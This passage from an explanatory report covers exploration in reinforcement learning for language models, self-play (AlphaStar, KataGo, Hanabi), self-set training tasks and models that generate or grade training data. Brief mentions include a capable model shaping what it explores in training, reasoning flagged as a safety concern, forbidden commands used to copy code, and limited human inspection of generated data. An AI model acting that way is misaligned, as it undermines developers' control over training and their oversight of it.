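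Large vocabularies and long answers make an entropy explosion likely in language models. A choice among three actions has a maximum entropy of 1.10 nats, while a choice among 200,000 tokens has a maximum of 12.2. The easiest way for a model to increase its entropy bonus is to spread probability over tokens that make no sense in context. If one token in 100 is nonsense, a 1,000-token answer contains about ten such tokens, and each makes the text that follows harder to predict, which raises entropy further.

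Jiang and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to plausible tokens and only at the points in an answer where the model was most uncertain. They also aimed for the starting level of entropy instead of the maximum. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 44.2% without a bonus, 44.5% with the ordinary bonus and 46.1% with the restricted one.

Developers can also raise the temperature when the model writes its attempts. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four attempts, with one more predictable attempt at a temperature of 0.3 and three at 1.2. All four count towards the group's average, but the model learns only from the three at the higher temperature. A success at the higher temperature gets a larger advantage when the low-temperature attempt fails. For example, if two of the three high-temperature attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1 if the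 low-temperature attempt fails, but only 0.58 if it succeeds.

The second part of the method decides which tokens get the credit. It compares the model's probabilities for each token at the two temperatures and gives more weight to tokens where they differ most. Lin and colleagues tested models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on six mathematics tests, with these average accuracies:

| Training method | 14 billion | 32 billion |
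|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| GRPO at a temperature of 0.3 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| GRPO at a temperature of 1.2 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus of 0.0001 | 67.8 | not reported |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus of 0.001 | 66.7 | not reported |
| Two temperatures | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| Two temperatures and token weights | 69.4 | 70.2 |

A higher temperature alone added 0.5 points to the smaller model's score. The entropy bonus added 0.8 points or took away 0.3, depending on its size. Mixing temperatures added 1.2 points, and the token weights another 1.2. These differences are small next to the 6.2 points the smaller model gained from ordinary GRPO. Some of the tests are also short (each year's AIME has only 30 problems), so a half-point difference between two averages may be chance.

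### Different words, same approach

Raising the temperature changes a model's choice of individual tokens, which may not change anything important about its answer. A model can write "so x equals 4" or "hence x is 4" without changing the mathematics. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, make the same point about models that act in text-based games. "Open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but have different results, while two very different sentences may describe the same action.

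The first test used a language model with 8 billion parameters on a bandit problem with 500 pulls. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the model chose the best arm in only 10% of pulls, because it usually settled early on a worse one, like the greedy learner with two arms. At a temperature of 1.5, it chose the best arm about 68% of the time but gave more invalid answers. Its regret was 35, compared with 26 for Thompson sampling.

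Gurjar and colleagues instead ask the model for a list of different actions, score each one as a whole and then draw one at random. This lowered the regret to 29. In one set of text games, another 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 31% to 46% with a version of this method. Temperature worked fairly well in the bandit, where naming a different arm is enough to take a different action, but in a long solution, a different approach may require a series of unusual tokens that fit together.

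Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, tested the difference between wording and approach during training. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For this kind of training, the best possible policy is:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a complete answer, π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Suppose the model has two correct methods, which it uses in 40% and 2% of its attempts. Even if training removed every wrong answer, the rarer method would make up only 2/42, or about 5%, of attempts.

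Lee and colleagues changed the penalty to favour some answers over others. One version favoured rare tokens, another favoured points where the model was choosing between several plausible continuations, and a third varied the penalty at random. The model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 26.6% with ordinary GRPO, 26.7% with random variation, 25.2% when the penalty favoured rare tokens and 28.4% when it favoured points of choice. Among correct solutions to AIME problems, the share that used proof by contradiction rose from 0.8% with ordinary GRPO to 3.3% when the penalty favoured points of choice. The researchers identified these proofs by keywords, which is a rough measure. They also note that their method only shifts probability between answers the starting model could already give.

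### Noise in the weights

A higher temperature brings token probabilities closer together but never changes their order. If the right next token is the model's third choice, it stays third at every temperature. Noise in the network's weights can move that token to first place, and the same noise influences the whole answer.

Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) built this into GRPO in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*. Their method also learns how much noise to add to each weight. In their best version, four noisy copies of the model each write four attempts at a problem, and the algorithm compares all 16. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 43.0% to 44.0% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 46.9% for another. The first gain is about one and a half times its standard error and the second about three times, so the evidence is stronger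 for the second model. An entropy bonus lowered the accuracy of both models, to 42.4% and 43.0%. Using several noisy copies also reduced the number of groups in which every advantage was zero.

Evolution strategies train a model without GRPO. The developer scores many noisy copies of a network and moves the weights towards the noise that did well. Researchers long doubted that this could work for language models, which have billions of weights, because earlier experiments had used 10,000 or more copies of networks with at most a few million. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that 30 copies can be enough. Each copy always picks its most probable token, so all the variation comes from the weights.

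Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number from a few given numbers, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO setting and 20.1% for PPO. A model with half a billion parameters rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies, but stayed at or below 0.5% with PPO and GRPO. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model and used the same settings for all the evolution runs. Still, the result comes from a single kind of puzzle with short answers.

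Evolution strategies can improve a model even when every noisy copy is worse than the original. Suppose the original scores 50, and the noise lowers the score of each of 30 copies by 5 points. A small part of each copy's noise also happens to help or hurt on the task, adding or subtracting 1 point, so half the copies score 46 and half score 44. The algorithm uses only each copy's score relative to the average, so it moves the weights towards the noise of the better half and away from that of the worse half.

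The helpful parts of the noise line up in this average and keep their full effect of 1 point, while the damaging parts differ between copies and mostly cancel. If damage grows with the square of the noise's size, averaging 30 unrelated sets of noise cuts the damage from 5 points to 5/30, or 0.17. The updated model scores about 50.8, although no copy scored above 46. Similarly, an attempt in GRPO only has to be better than the others in its group to be useful. Both methods fail when all the scores are the same.

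### Problems that no attempt solves

Qu and colleagues studied the case where GRPO gets no signal, using problems that their 4-billion-parameter model failed in all of 128 attempts. They trained the model on these problems in several ways. Adding an entropy bonus didn't make more problems solvable than ordinary training did, and the model's entropy exploded early in training. Loosening the upper clipping limit also raised entropy without helping. These results don't contradict the small gains Lin and colleagues got from a bonus, because Lin's team measured average accuracy on tests where the starting model already got about 61% right.

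Another remedy is to reward the model for the chance that at least one of its attempts succeeds, as in the retry objective for game-playing agents. An attempt earns credit only for what it adds to the others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) improves how this credit is calculated. On five mathematics tests, its method outperformed ordinary GRPO and raised the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts by 5.2% over an earlier method with the same goal. When Qu and colleagues tried this kind of objective on their hard problems, it did worse than ordinary training. If no attempt is correct, there is still nothing to reward, and when one is, the objective narrows the difference in reward between right and wrong attempts.

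Adding easier problems, in the hope that the model would apply what it learned from them, also made it worse at the hard ones. After training on the hard problems alone, the model solved them in 13.6% of attempts. When Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easier problems, the rate fell to 2.2%, because training concentrated on problems that already gave rewards.

Giving the model hints helped. For each problem, Qu and colleagues' hint was the shortest opening of a known solution, usually written by a person, from which the model could finish correctly at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. Suppose a problem needs an idea that the model has once in 200 attempts, and that it can finish the solution from there once in five attempts. Without a hint, it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a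 success. If the hint supplies the idea, that chance rises to 97%.

The model also got better at solving the problems without hints. Its chance of solving a hard problem at least once in 16 attempts was 42.5% after training with hints, 32.9% after training without them, and 12.4% after training to imitate the complete solutions. When training also included 1,000 easier problems, hints raised its accuracy per attempt from 2.2% to 14.0%.

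Qu and colleagues suggest that the model often goes back over earlier steps while it reasons, and so practises working from points it could reach without the hint. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse on problems without them.

This kind of help requires a known solution that the model can use. It also gives the developer more control over what the model tries, but that control is limited because a sufficiently capable model could shape what it explores in training.

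## What happens when agents learn from each other?

The agents described so far learned in environments with fixed rules. A slot machine, for example, pays out with the same probability on the thousandth pull as on the first. When agents A and B learn in the same environment, the return A can expect from an action changes as B learns, so A's older data describe how B used to behave.

Researchers use self-play to make agents learn from each other because it gives each agent an endless supply of opponents at about its own level. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) traces the idea back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

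### Choosing at random on purpose

Rock-paper-scissors shows how an opponent changes the role of randomness. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. If a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who notices can play paper every time, winning half the games and losing a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per game. An opponent can exploit any strategy except picking each move with probability 1/3.

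When both players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, neither can gain by changing policy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of policies a Nash equilibrium. An agent in a bandit should make fewer random choices as it learns, but a rock-paper-scissors player still has to choose at random even after learning everything about the game. No opponent can exploit this policy, but it doesn't exploit opponents either, and it averages 0 even against one who always plays rock.

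Two learners may never find this policy if each one only learns to beat the other's latest move. Suppose A plays rock and B plays paper. A switches to scissors, B to rock, A to paper, B to scissors, A to rock and B to paper, and after six updates both are back where they started. Every update beat the opponent's current move, so each learner's latest results look excellent. Extra exploration does not help, because a learner that tries all three moves only finds the next winning move sooner. DeepMind describes the underlying problem as forgetting, where an agent can keep beating its latest opponent while it loses the ability to beat an earlier one.

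### Opponents from the past

One remedy is to save old versions of the agent and train against all of them. In fictitious self-play, each new policy is the best answer to an equal mixture of all previous policies. If the first policy plays rock, the next plays paper. Against a mixture of one rock and one paper, paper is still best, because it draws half the games and wins the other half. Against one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. If the learner switches whenever there is such a tie, its first ten policies are:

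rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper

Rock appears four times, while paper and scissors appear three times each. Each move's share gets closer to one third as the list grows. The latest policy still plays a single move and is easy to beat, but the mixture of all the policies in the list is a good strategy.

Playing every old version equally often wastes games on opponents the agent already beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this when they trained AlphaStar, a program for a video game in which players gather resources and build armies. They chose opponent B with probability:

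P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

Here x_B is the agent's win rate against B, and the sum runs over all saved opponents C. The function f(x) = (1 − x)^p favours the hardest opponents, and f(x) = x(1 − x) favours those near the agent's own level. For an agent with three saved opponents, and p = 2, the shares of games are:

| Choice of opponent | Agent wins 95% | Agent wins 70% | Agent wins 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
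| All equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Hardest first | 0.3% | 12% | 87% |
| Near the agent's own level | 11% | 50% | 38% |

### AlphaStar's league

Old versions of one agent may all share the same gaps. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft II agent that fights well with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training steers it away from aircraft. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions that makes an air attack work, because the game offers about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and takes thousands of actions.

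AlphaStar therefore got much of its variety from human players. It first learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized for moving away from that imitation policy, and in some games it received extra reward for following a strategy drawn at random from the human data.

The researchers trained a league of 12 agents to keep the opponents varied. The league had three types of agent, with one or two of each type for each of the game's three races.

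| Type | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% players they can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents, current or past | Every time the league saves a copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | All saved players | 25% of the time when the league saves a copy |

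The main agents had to beat everyone, while the exploiters only had to find weaknesses, much as a practice partner might repeat the one attack a friend can't handle. The exploiters' strategies did not have to work against anyone else. Returning the exploiters to the imitation policy let them find a different weakness.

Over 44 days, the league saved almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% for the imitation policy alone. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play also produced a highly rated agent, but it was worse at beating its own past versions. In the full league, new players largely dominated old ones, which suggests that training was not cycling through the same strategies.

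AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so these ratings measure its strength against opponents who did not know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test does not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

### Blind spots in a superhuman player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in the game of Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained opponents solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, a program trained by self-play that was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponents used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. They still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. However, amateur players beat these opponents.

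This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again, since KataGo beats strong professionals, amateurs beat the new opponents, and the new opponents beat KataGo. Other researchers had argued that such loops become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. An idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but Go has far too many positions for real training to get there. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, but is less likely to remove one that shows up only against a style of play KataGo itself would never use.

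KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that exposed the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this was not enough. One newly trained opponent exploited a different weakness and won 91% of games against the strongest version from the end of 2023, although it did worse than earlier opponents had when KataGo searched more deeply. An exploiter in AlphaStar's league looks for such weaknesses during training, but it also finds only some of them.

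### Conventions that strangers do not share

Agents that learn to cooperate through self-play can become so adapted to their training partners that they play badly with others. Hanabi is a card game, scored out of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about colour and number. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents that averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with partners from separate runs of the same method.

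The agents had developed private conventions. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Either meaning works if both players share it, and the rules favour neither.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one, and they get a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. A pair trained together settles on one of the nine and earns 1. Two players from different training runs may have settled on different levers, so they match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both identify without having trained together.

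Their method, other-play, uses randomness to remove the arbitrary choices. It gives each agent a random relabelling of the colours in each training game. With five colours there are 120 possible relabellings, so agents can't rely on a code that depends on the fifth colour and need hints that work under any labelling.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
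|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are nearly identical, so a developer who tested agents only with their own partners would have missed the problem. Twenty people from a board-game club also played with two of the agents, averaging 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

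Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it still allows some private codes, such as using a hint of any colour to request a particular move. A later method, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) explains that at the method's first level, a hint has only its literal meaning. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that scores between AI players do not necessarily predict how well they cooperate with humans, so agreement with people has to be tested separately.

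### Learning from someone else's experience

An agent can also learn from another without playing against it, by training on the other's recorded experience. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using pairs of agents with the same design. The active agent learned by playing Atari games. The passive agent started from different random weights and trained on the same data in the same order, but never chose an action during training. They modelled this setup on a 1963 experiment in which two young animals saw the same scenes, but only the one that controlled where the pair went developed normal vision.

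The passive agents generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agents learned from successfully. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations, averaged across 57 games.

A passive agent, which trains on another player's actions, can fail to correct its errors about actions that player seldom takes. Suppose action 1 is worth 10, action 2 is worth 3, and an agent's network wrongly puts action 2 at 11. An active agent takes action 2, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. A passive agent keeps training on data from a player that takes action 1. If that player uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.01 and 18 actions, it takes action 2 only about once in 1,800 steps. Meanwhile, training on action 1 can shift the estimate for action 2, through the same spillover that causes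 policy churn. The error shows only when the passive agent has to choose actions itself.

Ostrovski and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Giving the passive agent the active agent's training targets barely narrowed the gap between them, and extra training on the same data widened it. Making the active agent act more randomly helped the passive agent catch up somewhat, though too much randomness lowers the active agent's score. Randomness in the environment did not help, because it added no new actions to the data.

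In the most striking test, researchers froze a trained agent and continued to train an exact copy on the frozen agent's games. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance decayed rapidly, even though it began as a good player and trained on data from its own starting policy.

When 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The gap also shrank greatly, though not in every game, when the passive agent learned to reproduce the active network's outputs instead of learning from rewards. This kind of training is closer to how a student language model imitates its teacher.

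### Language models that set their own tasks

In a game of Go, the rules determine who won. Language models that train each other on reasoning need another way to determine which answers are right. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, uses a Python interpreter. One model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python also checks these answers.

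As solver, the model earns a reward for each correct answer. As proposer, it earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a task it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. Tasks that it always or never solves earn nothing. This steers the model towards proposing hard tasks that it can still solve.

A model with 7 billion parameters improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems averaged 48.6 across both kinds of test. Larger models gained more, with average scores rising by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A model from a different family gained 3.2 points, less than it gained from human-selected mathematics problems, and it occasionally produced reasoning that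 Zhao and colleagues considered a safety concern.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real software. One model plants a bug in an existing codebase and then tries to repair it. A repair succeeds if it passes the software's tests. The reward for planting a bug is −1 if the bug fails a series of automatic checks, and −0.8 if every repair attempt succeeds or every one fails. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed. For example, it is 0.775 when one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.1 when half do.

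The model gained 10.4 points on one standard test of repairing real software and 7.8 on a harder one. It also outperformed a model trained on problem descriptions and tests from people. But the reward alone did not produce varied bugs. With simple instructions, the planted bugs became superficial one-line changes that taught the solver little. The researchers got better results by telling the model to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes, and by turning failed repairs into new bugs.

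These rewards also depend on variety in the solver's answers. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) shows that when the solver's entropy collapses, the task-setter has nothing to learn from either, because it earns no reward for problems that the solver always or never solves.

Wei and colleagues argue that a model practising only with a Python interpreter could master Python but never learn what real codebases contain. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. Starting from random weights, one model wrote programs and another learned to predict their output. Neither model trained on natural data, but the predictor's error on it fell predictably as the researchers used more compute for self-play. This shows that some structure carries over to natural data, but not that self-play can teach facts about the world.

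### Checking the tasks as well as the answers

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) examines which check keeps such training stable. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs and predicted their output. In some runs, a filter accepted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. The model was rewarded for predictions that either matched the real output or agreed with its other attempts at the same task. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every accepted program has exactly one possible output.

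| Task filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Real output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Rewarding agreement is risky. If 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and four give the right one, each wrong attempt gets a reward of 0.75 and each right one gets 0.25, so training makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 agree, every advantage is zero and training no longer moves the model away from the wrong answer. This did not happen in the reported runs with the filter on.

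Without the filter, even rewards based on real outputs failed in Python. The model had started to write programs whose output changed from one run to the next, so there was no right answer to learn. The tiny language rules out such programs, so it didn't need a filter to remove them.

Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice from test accuracy. When the filter let through 5% of the programs that failed its check, test accuracy hardly moved, but the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy in training widened from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, accuracy on the practised task fell to 0.004, while the average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level. Even with the strict filter, learning stalled late in training as the model ran out of new problems, with less than 1% of the proposed tasks eligible for the training pool. Loosening the filter did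 not fix this.

An interpreter can't check answers to mathematics questions written in ordinary language, so R-Zero, a 2025 system, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It favours questions on which the solver's attempts disagree. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that the solver's average score on seven mathematics tests peaked in the third round of training. After ten rounds, it was 11.57 points below the untrained model's score.

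A stronger outside model examined the questions. The share of valid ones fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, as more questions became ambiguous or contradictory. Among the questions R-Zero selected, the share was even lower, at 27.6%, probably because attempts at an ambiguous question tend to disagree. The questions also became less varied. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round, and R-Zero missed many of the repeats because it compared only their wording. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers also fell, from 79% to 63%.

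Li and colleagues' remedy starts with outside labels from the stronger model, which marks a set of questions as valid or invalid. The solver learns from these labels to reject flawed questions. A frozen copy of the original model then compares each new question with eight others and rejects the question if it repeats any of them. A new question passes about 43% of the time if 10% of the other questions are of the same type, and about 6% of the time if 30% are. After ten rounds, the model scored 5.75 points above its starting level.

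Systems that can run their tasks are adding further checks. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a planted bug enters training only if it passes execution checks, and a frozen teacher attempts the same repair as the student. Subjects such as creative writing have no program to run and no solve rate to measure. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that models setting tasks in these subjects drift towards clean, familiar tasks, neglect rarer and more demanding ones, and cannot reliably tell whether a task is too easy or too hard.

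## How do models train other models today?

Self-play is one way to get training material from a model. Developers also have models rewrite web pages, demonstrate tasks, grade answers and write exercises, and some train a model on the answers it gives most often. People still choose the sources, write the instructions and inspect samples, but they read very few of the examples or grades.

### Text that a model writes

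Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Web pages vary greatly in quality, so developers now have existing models rewrite many of them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for a model with 400 billion parameters. The data company DatologyAI selected good documents from the web. An existing model then rephrased them, for example by turning a page into questions and answers, explaining the content more as a teacher would, or fitting the same information into less text. The new model trained on the rephrased text as it would on any other text.

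DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens this way, including about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of program code. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the generated text went into that mix, it made up about 40% of the total.

Other developers directly publish the share of their training data that is generated. A table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) shows that generated web text makes up 30% of the roughly 23 trillion tokens in the mix for a model called Soofi. The same table gives 32% for Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from the chip maker NVIDIA. Both figures exclude other kinds of generated data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists fifteen categories of pretraining data, and at least five are synthetic, including exercises in science and programming.

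Generated text can also fill gaps where people have written little. For *Tucano 2*, a Portuguese-language model, three versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 generated 9.3 billion tokens from sources such as legal texts, blogs and university theses, according to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10.6 trillion tokens, including summaries, tests and translations between programming languages derived from real code.

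NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) measured the effect of training on such material. The company took a version of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano from late in its pretraining and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. Including a set of legal data, much of which a model had written or cleaned up, raised average accuracy on more than 100 legal tasks from 64.6% to 74.7%. In a separate test, models wrote new exercises based on the training questions of many public benchmarks. Adding these exercises raised the score on a set of very hard science questions from 30.8 to 41.9 but hardly changed the average mathematics score (87.6 to 87.9).

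Some of these gains may come from practice with the tests' format. NVIDIA kept the benchmarks' test questions out of the process, but the exercises follow the same structure and answer format. One of the legal datasets has the legal benchmark's name in its title.

In fine-tuning, which follows pretraining, the student learns from examples of how to respond or carry out a task. The teacher often produces these examples. To teach Nemotron 3 Ultra to use a computer's command line, NVIDIA had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 issue commands in a live terminal and react to the results, producing about 370,000 conversations. For software repair, two other models tried to fix real bugs that users had reported. A program then discarded attempts that could teach bad habits, such as using forbidden commands to copy code from elsewhere or cycling endlessly between editing and testing.

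People wrote the rules for that program and decided which data NVIDIA could legally use. The company kept about 21,700 of the more than 97,000 demonstrations of online research in a public collection, because the licences on the other sources did not clearly allow commercial use.

Developers can train many student models on the same generated data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on NVIDIA's instruction data, which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated. Anyone who distributes a model trained on these data must also follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Soofi's developers used the same collection and included its mathematics examples twice in their second training phase.

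### Distillation from a stronger teacher

Because a teacher's demonstrations do not cover the student's own mistakes, developers also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer. The teacher reads the same text and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student towards them. A common measure of the gap between the two at one token is:

D = Σ_v π_S(v) log(π_S(v)/π_T(v))

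Here π_S and π_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible token v. If the student gives one token 70% and another 30%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%, the gap is 0.58. The gap is zero when they agree. A 1,000-token answer gives the student 1,000 corrections, whereas a verifiable reward gives it one number for the whole answer.

To combine specialists into one model, NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers, each for a particular domain, in parallel with the main student. The student then wrote its own attempts, and the teachers guided it token by token. With this approach, each teacher can train with a recipe suited to its domain, and the developer still gets a single model.

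How much the student gains depends partly on the teacher. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used distillation to prepare a student with 3 billion parameters for later reinforcement learning, and compared teachers with 3, 14 and 32 billion. On separate sets of health and science questions, the student's best score was higher with the middle teacher than with the smallest, and the largest teacher added a smaller improvement. The scores were another language model's judgments of the answers.

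People can inspect little of this kind of training, because each correction is a long list of probabilities and nobody could usefully read millions of them. People choose the teachers and the prompts, then test the finished student.

### Models that grade answers

Many qualities of a good answer, such as clarity or sound medical advice, cannot be checked mechanically. With AI feedback, a model scores the answers instead. Its scores can be used directly as rewards or to train a separate reward model that predicts them. Either way, the student learns much as it does from verifiable rewards.

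Developers use models to grade other models' answers mainly because it costs less than using people. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, say that AI feedback greatly reduces the cost of human annotation. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 prompts with 16 attempts at each. At three minutes per answer, people would need 8,000 hours to grade every answer once, which is about four years of full-time work for one person. The student model's answers also change after every update, so new answers need grading throughout training.

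A grader often works from a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. If a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and last scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. In *OPD Before RL*, the grader returned its decisions without explanations. To check such a grade, a person has to read the whole answer and rubric.

Developers can also write down general principles and have a model apply them. A well-known version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The student answers a prompt, criticises its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become fine-tuning data. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices become the reward signal.

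NVIDIA also used written rules to make safety data. It matched each prompt with a policy on how to respond, and a model wrote its reasoning and answer to fit that policy. This produced about 45,000 examples in English. To cover six more languages, NVIDIA translated the examples by machine, translated them back, and discarded any whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, which removed 10–15% per language. Staff then looked at the translations with the highest and lowest scores to see whether the filter was working. People influenced the policy and the filter but read only a small part of the final set of about 135,000 examples.

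In Li and colleagues' experiments with self-set mathematics questions, labels from a stronger model helped the solver finish above its starting score instead of well below it. A filter for repeated questions also contributed.

### Tasks and tests that models write

Agents need environments to practise in, and these take much longer to build than a question and its answer. A typical environment for software work contains an instruction, some starting files, and tests that decide whether the agent succeeded. A model can write all of these, along with a reference solution. A program then runs the solution, and the developer keeps the environment only if the solution passes the tests. The student practises in the accepted environments, and the tests determine its rewards.

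*Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of having a model write environments. Each method supplied 100 verified training environments, and the table gives the percentage of tasks on two benchmarks that the student solved in a single attempt.

| How the model wrote the tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No generated tasks (starting model) | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Few-shot: imitating a few examples | 43.2 | 24.1 |
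| Self-Instruct: new tasks from earlier ones | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Evol-Instruct: rewriting tasks step by step | 46.8 | 25.6 |
| Envs-FORGE: choosing what to generate next | 49.2 | 29.4 |

The full method added 9.2 and 6.4 points to the starting model's scores on the two benchmarks. It beat the best simpler method by only 2.4 and 2.1 points, which may be partly chance, but all four methods improved on the starting model on both benchmarks. Each method used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce its 100 environments, or roughly 25,000 tokens per environment.

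When a program checks the solutions, people still have to judge whether the tests measure the right thing. A solution passes if its files meet the test's conditions, so a badly written test may accept an answer that does not do what the instruction asked. The systems described in the previous section, which plant and repair their own bugs, also need good tests.

### A model's own majority answer

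A developer may have questions from a new field but no answers, and no stronger model to provide them. *CoRE* (2026) sets out a procedure for this case, test-time reinforcement learning, in which the student writes N attempts at each question and the most common final answer becomes the label:

y* = the answer that appears most often among the N attempts

R_i = 1 if attempt i ends in y*, and 0 otherwise

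GRPO uses the rewards as if they came from a real check. As in R-Zero, the question-setting system described earlier, the most common answer counts as correct even if it is wrong.

This method is appealing because the model can keep learning after release. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, so the model cannot adapt when users bring it different kinds of questions. *CoRE* uses the correct answers only to evaluate the final model and analyse the results. People therefore check the model only after training, and only on questions with known answers.

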